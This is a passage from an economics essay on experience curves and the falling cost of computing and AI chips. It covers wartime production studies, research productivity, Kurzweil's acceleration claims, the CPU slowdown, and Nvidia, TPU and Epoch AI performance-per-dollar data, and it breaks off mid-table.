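A better test needs output that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price was one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three that remained by March 1942.

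Wartime output grew enormously, levelled off and then fell, while cumulative output kept rising, which helps separate the effect of experience from economies of scale. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. Economies of scale would be a poor explanation for that. Mishina found, by contrast, that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when Boeing cut production, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer say that this finding does not hold across their data.

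They used three collections of data. The most detailed has 152 monthly records of the labour needed to make particular aircraft, ships and vehicles, including previously unpublished records from Ford's archive. The second has costs for 523 military products at two dates, one early and one late in the war, and is available because Greenwald found a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third has indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department.

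For each collection, they related changes in cost to changes in cumulative output, with and without a time trend. The table shows their exponents converted to learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Cost per unit | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 46% |

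Leaving out the trend raises the learning rate in all three, as Nordhaus's argument predicts. Monthly output had a negligible effect once the regression included experience and time. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and outside progress contributed "in roughly similar proportions".

The contract-price result is the weakest. Its learning rate is not statistically significant when a trend is included, and the effect disappears when each branch has its own trend. The labour result still holds with separate trends. The split between experience and outside progress also depends on how much experience producers had before the war, which nobody recorded for most products. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated it for broad categories such as aircraft, and found that no plausible estimate would raise the share of outside progress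 above about 70%.

In the labour data, the time trend alone lowers the hours per unit by about 2.2% a month, or more than 20% a year. Outside progress, such as general scientific advances, could hardly be that fast. The trend probably also includes new machinery and better-organised factories, and wartime spending paid for many of these. If so, some of the progress that the regression attributes to time was a response to demand, though not to accumulated experience.

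The regressions also omit research, because no monthly records of it exist for individual products. Spending on military research grew fast during the war, so the estimated effects of experience and time may each include some of its benefits. The study therefore shows that costs fell faster when cumulative output grew faster, but it does not show that workers and managers were learning from practice.

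Another problem for AI hardware is that wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out that this limits how far their results apply to products that go through successive designs. Their evidence supports learning within one generation of chips but provides little evidence on whether that learning carries over to the next.

### Research effort

Chips have improved through extensive deliberate research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew by about 35% a year throughout, so each researcher contributed less and less to the growth rate. Their 2017 working paper of the same title estimates that this contribution fell by 6.8% a year.

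To reach these figures, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Transistor density kept growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, must have fallen to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen so quickly in semiconductors because research effort grew so quickly, since each advance makes the next one harder to find.

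That suggestion leads back to a kind of experience curve. Let A be chip density and R the number of researchers, and suppose that research productivity falls in proportion to A^(−φ), where φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Then

(dA/dt) / A = k · R · A^(−φ)

where k is a constant. Solving this, and ignoring the small starting value, makes A proportional to the total research ever done, raised to the power 1/φ. This has the same form as Wright's law for performance, with cumulative research in place of cumulative output. Taking the growth rates of 35% for density and 6.8% for research, the exponent is about 5, so each doubling of cumulative research goes with about five doublings of density.

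We cannot tell from a power law in the data on chips whether engineers learned from making chips or from doing research. If a company produces more without hiring more researchers, its costs should fall faster under Wright's law, but not if research is what matters. If the number of researchers stopped growing, improvement would continue under the research equation but gradually slow down, however many chips the factories made.

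The effects of experience and research are hard to separate in practice because sales pay for research. A company that expects to sell more of a product can also spread the cost of improving it over more units. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a study of the chemical industry in which costs followed cumulative output most closely for products that had their own research projects on the manufacturing process. Higher output may have lowered costs there mainly by making research worthwhile. For AI chips, that would mean a surge in orders could speed up improvement even if manufacturers learned nothing from making chips, but probably only after the research had time to produce results.

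### Cumulative investment or calendar time

AI forecasters had a similar argument in 2025–26 about how to extrapolate METR's time horizons. One of them thought that a straight line over calendar time was a better guide than a model in which progress depends on investment in computing. The forecaster expected big changes, such as a halt to investment or a large speed-up from AI itself, to disrupt the trend, but smaller ones to have little effect. The forecaster cited semiconductors as a precedent, arguing that someone who had tried in 1990 to predict chip progress from revenue and investment would have done badly.

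The evidence was an informal chart generated by a chatbot. Chip progress did not track yearly revenue and investment very well. It tracked cumulative investment notably better, and calendar time slightly better still. Delaying the effect of investment by three years made no important difference. The chart stopped in 2010, about when the original version of Moore's law ended. The forecaster thought cumulative investment would fit better after that date, but only because companies cut investment as Moore's law faded, which would again be reverse causation.

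The chart is weak evidence. It covers a single industry, nobody tested it on data not used to fit it, and a slightly better fit means little when cumulative investment and time rise together. But it raises a fair question, which another participant asked: if a massive change in investment would break the trend, why wouldn't a moderate change alter it?

That participant also noticed that, over time, each doubling of cumulative investment had produced more doublings of performance. One would normally expect the opposite as a technology approaches its limits. A calendar trend would produce this pattern if the growth of cumulative investment slowed, because the measured exponent is m/g, which rises when g falls and m stays the same. The pattern could also mean that better chips helped engineers design better chips.

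The participant's proposed explanation was "serial progress", work that has to happen in sequence. Engineers often cannot start on one problem until they have solved another, and they have to wait for test results even with a larger budget. One example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest features on modern chips. Researchers demonstrated the basic optics in 1986, but chipmakers needed decades of further engineering before they could use the technology in production.

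Under this explanation, better tools would still speed progress up and harder problems would still slow it down, but the participant guessed that these effects roughly cancel unless one becomes very large. If so, doubling spending on AI hardware would speed up improvement much less than an experience curve predicts, except where the money lets engineers do in parallel what they previously did in sequence.

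## When an experience curve produces acceleration

Performance per dollar rises as X^b, where X is cumulative output, so if X grows at a steady rate g, performance per dollar grows at the constant rate b·g. Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, pointed out that when an industry doubles every 18 months, it makes as much new storage in the next 18 months as in its entire history. Each 18-month period therefore doubles cumulative output and cuts costs by the same percentage.

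Acceleration needs an extra ingredient. Let u be the yearly rate at which better designs lower the constant a, the cost of the first unit. The growth rate of performance per dollar is then

r = b·g + u

and it can rise only if b, g or u rises. Since g can rise either for outside reasons or because lower prices increase sales, there are four routes to acceleration. The examples below start from b = 0.32, with cumulative output doubling every two years. If u is zero, cost then falls by 10.5% a year.

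### Faster growth in output

Suppose that annual output, after a long period of doubling every two years, begins to double every year. In the long run, cost will fall by 20% a year instead of 10.5%, but it will reach that rate gradually because producers have already made many units. If they had made 2 million units by the time of the change, cumulative output rises to 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33 million over the next five years. Cost falls by 12% in the first year, then by 15%, 17%, 18% and 19%.

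A single increase in the growth rate of output can therefore look like several years of gradual acceleration. An analyst with data from only the first three years could not tell whether the rate was about to level off. For the acceleration to continue, the growth rate of output has to keep rising, with output doubling every year, then every six months, then every three months. Any industry growing this way would soon run short of factories, materials or customers.

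### Lower prices that raise sales

Experience can also speed up its own growth. Suppose that producers sell at cost and that sales depend only on price. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, annual sales are proportional to C^(−ε). Cost is a·X^(−b), and annual sales are what cumulative output gains each year, so

dX/dt = k · X^(bε)

where k is a constant. Dividing by X gives the growth rate of cumulative output:

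g = k · X^(bε − 1)

If bε is below 1, the growth rate g falls as output accumulates, and growth is slower than exponential. If bε equals 1, g is constant, and growth is exponential. If bε is above 1, g rises as output accumulates, and growth is faster than exponential. The threshold is therefore an elasticity ε of 1/b, which is about 3.1 when b = 0.32.

The table shows four industries after five years. Cumulative output in each of them was doubling every two years at the start.

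| Price elasticity (ε) | bε | Doubling time after five years | Yearly fall in cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 4.4 years | 5% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.2 years | 7% |
| 3.125 | 1 | 2 years | 10.5% |
| 4 | 1.28 | 1 year | 19% |

Above the threshold, the solution is a hyperbola:

X(t) = K · (t* − t)^(−1/(bε − 1))

Here K is a constant and t* is the date when output would become infinite. In the last row of the table, that happens a little over ten years after the start. Since infinite output is impossible, one of the assumptions must fail before then, most likely because buyers run out of money or uses, or because factories cannot keep up.

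An elasticity of 3.1 is a demanding requirement. It means that a 10% price cut raises sales by 39%, so buyers spend 25% more. At the threshold, with output doubling every two years, their total spending has to grow by 27% a year indefinitely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth*, people found more applications for computers as prices fell, but with diminishing returns. If so, the elasticity probably declines eventually. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also report that usage rose substantially as computing became cheaper, but they do not estimate an elasticity.

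Below the threshold, the feedback can amplify a boom in demand that has other causes, but it cannot start one. If there is no outside progress, cumulative output in Nordhaus's equations grows at a rate of d/(1 − bε), where d is the growth rate of demand at a constant price. With ε = 2, that is 2.8 times d, so if d rises from 10% to 20% a year, output growth rises from 28% to 56%.

### A steeper curve

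Cost also falls faster if the exponent rises. If b goes from 0.32 to 0.5 while output grows as before, cost falls 16% a year instead of 10.5%. A steeper curve also strengthens the demand feedback, because it lowers the threshold elasticity from 3.1 to 2.

The exponent can rise when producers add a new source of learning. If chipmakers' experience improves hardware in proportion to X^(b₁), and programmers' experience makes programs run faster on it in proportion to X^(b₂), overall performance improves in proportion to the product, X^(b₁ + b₂). Gray estimated that from 1985, hardware improved by 60% a year and software by 40%. Together they multiplied performance by 2.24 a year, whereas doubling it through hardware alone would have taken almost 18 months. Gray did not relate either rate to output, so his figures show how the gains multiply but not that experience caused them.

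Each new source of learning raises the rate of improvement once, and improvement is then exponential at the higher rate. The rate falls if a source runs out, which Young's account of bounded learning implies will happen. In the λ model, better carry-over between generations lowers costs only once, so it makes the curve look steeper for only a generation or two.

### More frequent or better generations

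The remaining route is through u, the contribution of new designs. If each generation lowers a by a fraction f, and generations are T years apart, then

u = −ln(1 − f) / T

If each generation lowers *a* by 30% and generations are two years apart, cost falls by 25% a year when combined with the 10.5% annual decline from experience. If a new generation arrives every year and still lowers *a* by 30%, cost falls by 37% a year. Keeping the two-year interval but increasing the reduction in *a* to 50% has almost the same effect.

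A faster release schedule does not necessarily make cost fall faster. If engineers make the same progress as before but release it in two steps instead of one, each step lowers a by only 16%, and cost still falls by 25% a year. The faster schedule may even raise costs, because halving the interval halves the number of chips in each generation, which makes the final unit cost 25% higher if no experience carries over. As with the other routes, a single change in f or T leads to a new constant rate. Continuing acceleration requires ever shorter intervals or ever larger improvements.

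### Chains of S-shaped curves

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit, so their progress follows an S-shaped curve. If a successor takes over before the old technology stalls, the curves form a chain. If each technology multiplies performance per dollar by F over the T years before the next one replaces it, the chain's average growth rate is ln(F)/T.

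If each technology improves performance per dollar by a factor F of 100, and a successor arrives every T = 20 years, performance per dollar doubles every three years on average, and the chain of S-curves looks like a slightly wavy exponential. If T shrinks to ten years, the doubling time shrinks to a year and a half. If each interval were half as long as the one before, starting at 20 years, infinitely many technologies would fit into 40 years. If the intervals grew longer, progress would slow down. A chain of S-curves can therefore have any overall shape, so explaining acceleration requires explaining why the successors arrive when they do.

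The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument that improvements in computing arrive faster and faster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought with each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. He divided this history into five paradigms (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) and expected a sixth to take over when engineers could no longer shrink transistors, which he thought would happen by 2019.

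He gave two reasons for the acceleration: engineers use the products of one stage to create the next, and people devote more resources to improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The second reason resembles the demand feedback, with development budgets in place of sales. It would also need to be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Kurzweil wrote that the pressure to find a new paradigm grows as the limits of the current one become apparent. That gives engineers a motive to look for a successor, but it does not determine how long they will need or how good the successor will be. The transistor also does not fit the idea very well, because it appeared in 1947, a year after the first electronic automatic computer, when vacuum-tube computers had hardly begun to improve.

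The main objection to Kurzweil's evidence, raised by Lanier (2000) in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, is that such trends may come from connecting an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil answered that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating device from around 1901 with better price-performance than those of 2001. The lack of such a device shows only that computing became cheaper, which would also happen if the rate of improvement were constant. Lanier's objection matters most for the claim that the rate increased, because a few machines at either end of a chart can bend the curve.

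Dates are a further problem when the points are historical events instead of machines. Theodore Modis, another critic of Kurzweil, explains that the dates in his own list of milestones are generally averages over clusters of events. Grouping the events differently would change the intervals between milestones.

The choice of measure also matters. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) found no regular trend in the projectile energy of more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. They then combined projectile mass, rate of fire, range and muzzle velocity, looked for weights that made the combination follow a smooth curve, and obtained a faster-than-exponential trend lasting about 800 years. They acknowledge that they were looking for regularity and leave open whether the result measures performance. Cost per computation is a better measure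 because it is meaningful whether or not it follows a smooth curve.

*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* accuses Kurzweil of leaving out technologies that broke the pattern, but gives no examples. Memory chips would be a good example. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* reports that for about twenty years, manufacturers introduced a DRAM chip with four times the capacity every three years. From 1998, the capacity of new chips doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Those figures correspond to growth of 59%, 41% and 19% a year.

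### The long record of computing

Other histories of computing also find acceleration but disagree about when it happened. Gray used sources that overlapped with Kurzweil's and found three periods, the first much slower than the others. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation for 235 devices and let the trend change at fixed dates. The table converts his rates into doubling times.

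| Source | Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| | Around 2001 | 1 year |
| Gray | 1890–1960 | 7 years |
| | 1955–1985 | 2.3 years |
| | 1985–1999 | 1 year |
| Nordhaus | Before 1945 | No clear improvement |
| | 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
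| | 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| | 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

In Nordhaus's estimates, the rate of progress jumped in about 1945, declined for three decades, jumped again in about 1985 and then fell back slightly. This does not look like smooth acceleration, and only the two jumps are clearly significant as accelerations. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown between them. Kurzweil's and Gray's first periods both include the 1940s, so they average decades of slow progress with a few years of very fast progress. The result is an intermediate rate, which can make a sudden jump look like an early stage of gradual acceleration.

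Nordhaus's dates for each technology also suggest that the acceleration did not come from increasingly frequent paradigm shifts. Electromechanical machines begin in 1902, relays in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. The intervals are 37, 3, 14 and 15 years, and the microprocessor still had no successor 35 years later. The 1985 jump came in the middle of the microprocessor era. It also seems too large to come from denser chips alone. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip of 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 of 2000, an average doubling time of about two years. According to Nordhaus, computing performance from 1982 to 2001 grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would imply. Something besides the number of transistors was improving, which is consistent with engineers having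 added new sources of progress.

Mechanical calculators offer weak evidence that a surge in output can produce very little acceleration in improvement. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made 1,500 of them by 1890 and 910,000 by 1920, which is more than nine doublings. With a learning rate of 20%, costs should have fallen by about 87%. But he estimates that the cost of a computation fell by only about 1% a year between the late nineteenth century and the period 1900–39. If that rate applied from 1890 to 1920, the learning rate was between 3% and 4%. The evidence is weak because Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data from before 1945, and because his costs include the expense of operating the machines, which better manufacturing would not necessarily reduce.

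The six long data series that rule out a constant exponential rate in information technology come from *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). The series measure performance both with and without accounting for cost, and include only machines that set a new record, which leaves less room for picking convenient points. The paper fits a family of curves that allows growth to be faster or slower than exponential. Growth was faster than exponential in every series, and the doubling time kept shrinking.

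The curves that fitted the data were hyperbolas. Under a demand feedback above the threshold, cumulative output would follow a hyperbola, and so would performance per dollar, because it is a power of cumulative output. Such a feedback could therefore explain the fit, but Nagy and colleagues found that two exponentials joined at a single break described the data about as well. The joined exponentials scored slightly better in five of the six series, but not conclusively. A single increase in the growth of output or a new source of learning could produce such a break, so we cannot tell from the data whether the cause was continuing feedback or a single change.

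The hyperbolas reach infinity at a definite date, whereas growth after a break stays exponential until something else changes. Nagy and colleagues found the hyperbolas' dates far too uncertain to be useful. They also showed that a hyperbola can arise without any learning from production, if each innovation has many requirements and cannot happen until the last of them is met.

Singh and colleagues disagree that long-term growth is faster than exponential. They regard S-shaped segments as short-term variation around a constant rate, and cite many studies that they consider consistent with that view. These include Nordhaus's history of computing, even though one of that work's main findings is the break around the Second World War. Many of the other records cover only a few decades, and a technology could easily improve at a constant rate over such a period even if the rate changed over a century.

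*Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an investor's blog post, argues that the pace of innovation is independent of the economy because the Great Depression, the world wars and recessions did not meaningfully change the long-term trend. But even if output drove progress, a recession would have only a small effect. If sales are 30% below normal for a year in an industry whose cumulative output has been doubling every two years, cost falls by about 8% instead of 10.5%. That difference would be invisible on a chart where performance rises by many orders of magnitude. Nordhaus's break in the 1940s is also hard to reconcile with the claim about wars.

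### The slowdown in general-purpose processors

After 2005, central processing units (CPUs), the chips that run ordinary programs, improved more slowly. Coyle and Hampton used CPU benchmark results and prices to estimate how fast the cost of computation fell. Averaged over four benchmarks, the cost fell by 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. On one of the four benchmarks, it rose between 2015 and 2022.

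Part of the cause was physical. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption, a regularity known as Dennard scaling. When that ended, heat kept clock speeds from rising. Engineers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. This kept performance improving at about the old pace until 2015 for work that could be divided among the cores, but performance on single tasks improved more slowly after 2005.

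An experience curve with a fixed exponent can hardly account for this. Between the first and last periods, the rate of decline (on a logarithmic scale) fell to about one fourteenth. If cumulative output had been doubling every two years before 2005, it would have to double only about every 28 years after 2015, which seems unlikely. More plausibly, a source of improvement ran out, which lowers b or u however many chips the factories make. Prices may exaggerate the change, since demand for powerful processors was growing and there was a chip shortage during the pandemic, but Coyle and Hampton note that the slowdown began earlier.

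Graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once, came next. Their makers designed them for video, but from about 2010 researchers increasingly used them for machine learning. The cost of GPU computation fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. GPU progress had slowed too, but GPUs still improved much faster than CPUs.

Whether computing as a whole slowed down as much as CPUs did depends on how quickly buyers switched to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton did not have sales figures for GPUs, so they combined CPUs and GPUs under different assumptions about the GPU share.

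| GPU share by 2022 | Yearly fall in cost, 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CPUs only) | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| 5% | 36% | 19% | 4% |
| 45%, based on supercomputers | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| 50% | 36% | 19% | 17% |

If buyers switched quickly, the new technology made up for most of the slowdown in the old one after 2015. Even in that case, the cost of computing fell only about half as fast as it had in the early 2000s.

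## AI chips: performance per dollar across generations

Coyle and Hampton estimated that the cost of GPU computation fell by 17% a year between 2015 and 2022. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted exponential trends to the speed, memory, price and power consumption of 102 of these GPUs, released from 2007 to 2025.

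### Speed and memory

Chips can calculate faster if they store each number in fewer bits, though this makes the numbers less precise. AI programs work well with the lower precision, so the most relevant speed in the study is the one for 16-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.

| Measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.43 years |
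| Speed, 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5 years |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9 years |

Over ten years, these rates multiply 16-bit speed by almost 130 and bandwidth by less than 8. A program that needs a lot of data for each calculation therefore leaves much of a new chip's speed unused. An experience curve fitted to speed per dollar would also have an exponent more than four times as large as one fitted to bandwidth per dollar, even though both curves describe the same chips, sold in the same numbers.

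The prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of their performance-per-dollar calculations. The speeds are theoretical peaks, which real programs seldom reach.

Earlier estimates by Epoch AI were lower, at 36% a year for 16-bit speed and 30% for speed per dollar. Part of the difference comes from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI followed ordinary circuits and Tensor Cores separately, so its trends left out the jump in speed from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues included it because both kinds of circuit compete for space on a chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that 16-bit calculations on Tensor Cores were on average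 about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit calculations on the same chip. Including the jump makes sense for measuring past progress, but the resulting trend is a poor guide to future progress unless a similar jump occurs.

### Huang's law

Nvidia has claimed much faster progress. In 2018 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that over five years its GPUs had become 25 times as fast at simulating molecules, whereas Moore's law would have made them ten times as fast. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of the industry, a journalist at *IEEE Spectrum* named this "Huang's law", and the *Wall Street Journal* later applied the name to AI calculations.

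In 2024, Nvidia compared the P100 chip of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The gain is about 1,000 times in eight years, or 138% a year, but part of it comes from the change of number format and from sparsity. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the change from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4. Sparsity, which the B200 figure assumes, is a technique that skips multiplications by zero and doubles the speed if at least two of every four values are zero. Without the format change and sparsity, the gain is about 130 times, or 84% a year.

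Even 84% is higher than the long-run trend of 62%, mainly because Nvidia's comparison begins with the last generation before Tensor Cores. The B200 also joins two large pieces of silicon, so the gain per unit area is smaller still.

A faster chip with less precise arithmetic can still be worth more to its owner if AI models work equally well on it. The main objection to mixing number formats in one performance-per-dollar trend is that engineers cannot keep halving the bits, because after 4 bits they can only go to 2 and then to 1.

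### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a breakdown of the gains in how fast a single chip runs trained models. His 2023 version, described in Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, explains a 1,000-fold gain in about a decade. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the breakdown to the B200 and a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years.

| Source of gain | Up to 2023 | Up to 2024 |
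|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chips | – | 2× |

The largest gains, which came from using smaller number formats, are the hardest to repeat. Nvidia went from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, which leaves only two more halvings, to 2 bits and then 1. Even if each doubled the speed, chips would be only 4 times faster, and many models would probably be less accurate.

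Making instructions more complex can save little more energy. A chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode any instruction. A simple instruction that multiplies and adds a pair of numbers uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so this overhead is 20 times the arithmetic energy. A later instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic, and Dally puts its overhead at 16% of that. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save only about 14% of the instruction's total energy.

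Sparsity could bring further gains, but this depends as much on researchers finding models that work with more zeros as on the chips. Manufacturers can continue to improve the production process, though such improvements contributed only a factor of 3 in 12 years. Nvidia can also join more pieces of silicon together, but this raises performance per dollar much less than performance per chip, because a chip with more silicon costs more to make.

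Dally expects better number formats, sparsity and data movement to make hardware about 10 times as efficient, but gives no date. The Chip Letter expects progress to remain faster than Moore's law but to slow, because engineers have already used the easy gains.

Manufacturing, where economists have measured most of the learning in the chip industry, accounts for only about 13% of the thousandfold gain, calculated on a logarithmic scale. Designers produced most of the rest. Their work belongs mainly to u, the contribution of better designs, in the earlier formula for the growth of performance per dollar, r = b·g + u. Design also accounts for most of the improvement in Google's chips, though a smaller share. *TPU v4*, a 2023 paper by Google engineers, attributes about 40% of one generation's gain in performance per watt to better technology and the rest to design.

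### Design lessons in Google's TPUs

If designers learn from each generation, their experience could make u larger. The best-documented case is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a machine learning chip the company has used since 2015. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) explains how experience with three generations changed the designers' views and influenced the design of the next chip.

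Several of the lessons, which McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, quotes at length, concern mistakes or surprises that the engineers could hardly have foreseen:

- **Compilers.** A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Its authors make much of their progress only after the chip exists, when they can measure how long programs really take. A new chip therefore reaches its full potential much sooner if it can use the improvements that they made for the old one. Google's engineers decided to keep the compiler compatible across generations and not to worry about whether old machine code still ran.
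- **Wires.** Manufacturers improved logic circuits much faster than wires. The first TPU had one large core, but the next two generations had two smaller ones, which need shorter wires.
- **Cooling.** The third TPU used 450 watts and needed liquid cooling, which is economical only for several adjacent racks. That suits the large clusters that train models. Chips that run trained models have to be in data centres all over the world, so the engineers concluded that those chips need air cooling.
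- **Cost.** The engineers learned to aim for the best performance per dollar of total cost, including electricity and cooling, instead of the lowest purchase price.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reviews five generations of TPUs for training. The 2025 chip has the same basic layout as the 2017 one, but with more and larger units.

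| | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 | TPU v5p | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |

According to the review, a whole TPU supercomputer became 3,600 times as fast. Like Huang's law, this figure mixes number formats, comparing 16-bit speed in 2017 with 8-bit speed in 2025. With 16-bit speed in both years, the gain is about 1,800 times. Google achieved that gain by connecting 36 times as many chips and making each chip 50 times as fast.

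TPU v2 drew partly on experience older than the TPU. According to Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, its designers planned to invent no more than necessary. They borrowed ideas from Cray supercomputers of the 1970s and 1990s and adopted a 16-bit format that Google's programmers already used to save storage space. TPU v3 could have only limited changes to its logic because most of the team was still getting TPU v2 to work. Hatch and Mowery found that old and new processes in semiconductor factories competed for engineers in the same way.

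These accounts are good evidence that design knowledge and software carry over, but they come from engineers describing their own work and do not show how much money this saved. One comparison suggests the effect on the long-run rate of improvement is small. A factor of 50 in eight years is 63% a year, almost the same as the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia, even though Jouppi and colleagues say other companies changed their architectures more. The main advantage Jouppi and colleagues claim for a stable architecture is that tuned models are available as soon as a new TPU appears. This fits the model of carry-over, in which prior experience helps most at the start of a production run.

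### What buyers got for their money

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power customers bought per inflation-adjusted dollar in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It looked at purchases rather than just the specifications of the newest chips because buyers may still be spending most of their money on older ones. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon.

To compare chips with different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that is twice as fast with half as many bits scores the same. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers switched from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell.

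The next table adds up Epoch AI's figures for individual chips. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, and computing power is measured in billions of dollars' worth of H100s at that price. The total at the end of 2025, $572 billion, equals about 22 million H100s.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Cumulative computing power since 2023 | Cumulative spending since 2023 ($ billion) | Blackwell share of spending |
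|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | 10 | 11 | – |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 20 | 23 | – |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 34 | 39 | – |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 55 | 61 | – |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 82 | 88 | – |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 115 | 121 | – |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 165 | 159 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 232 | 201 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 317 | 244 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 432 | 295 | 72% |
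| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 572 | 355 | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip of 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. That is 49% a year, the same rate as the doubling since 2023. A comparison of only two chips is rough, but it doesn't suggest that performance per dollar has grown faster since 2023 than before.

### Fitting an experience curve

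The simplest fit uses one point for each year. Average performance per dollar was 0.88 in 2023, 1.09 in 2024 and 2.08 in 2025, while cumulative computing power at the end of each year was 34, 165 and 572. From 2023 to 2024, the experience exponent is

b = ln(1.09/0.88) / ln(165/34) ≈ 0.13

which is a learning rate of 9%. From 2024 to 2025, the exponent is 0.52 and the learning rate is 30%. Over both years together, the learning rate is 19%, very close to the classic 20%.

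This agreement is mostly luck. A regression on all twelve quarters gives a learning rate of 13%, because it includes 2023, when cumulative computing power grew tenfold and performance per dollar did not improve. Measuring experience in dollars spent instead of computing power gives 14%. The learning rate differs greatly between the two halves of the period.

| Quarters | Learning rate, cumulative computing power | Learning rate, cumulative spending |
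|---|---|---|
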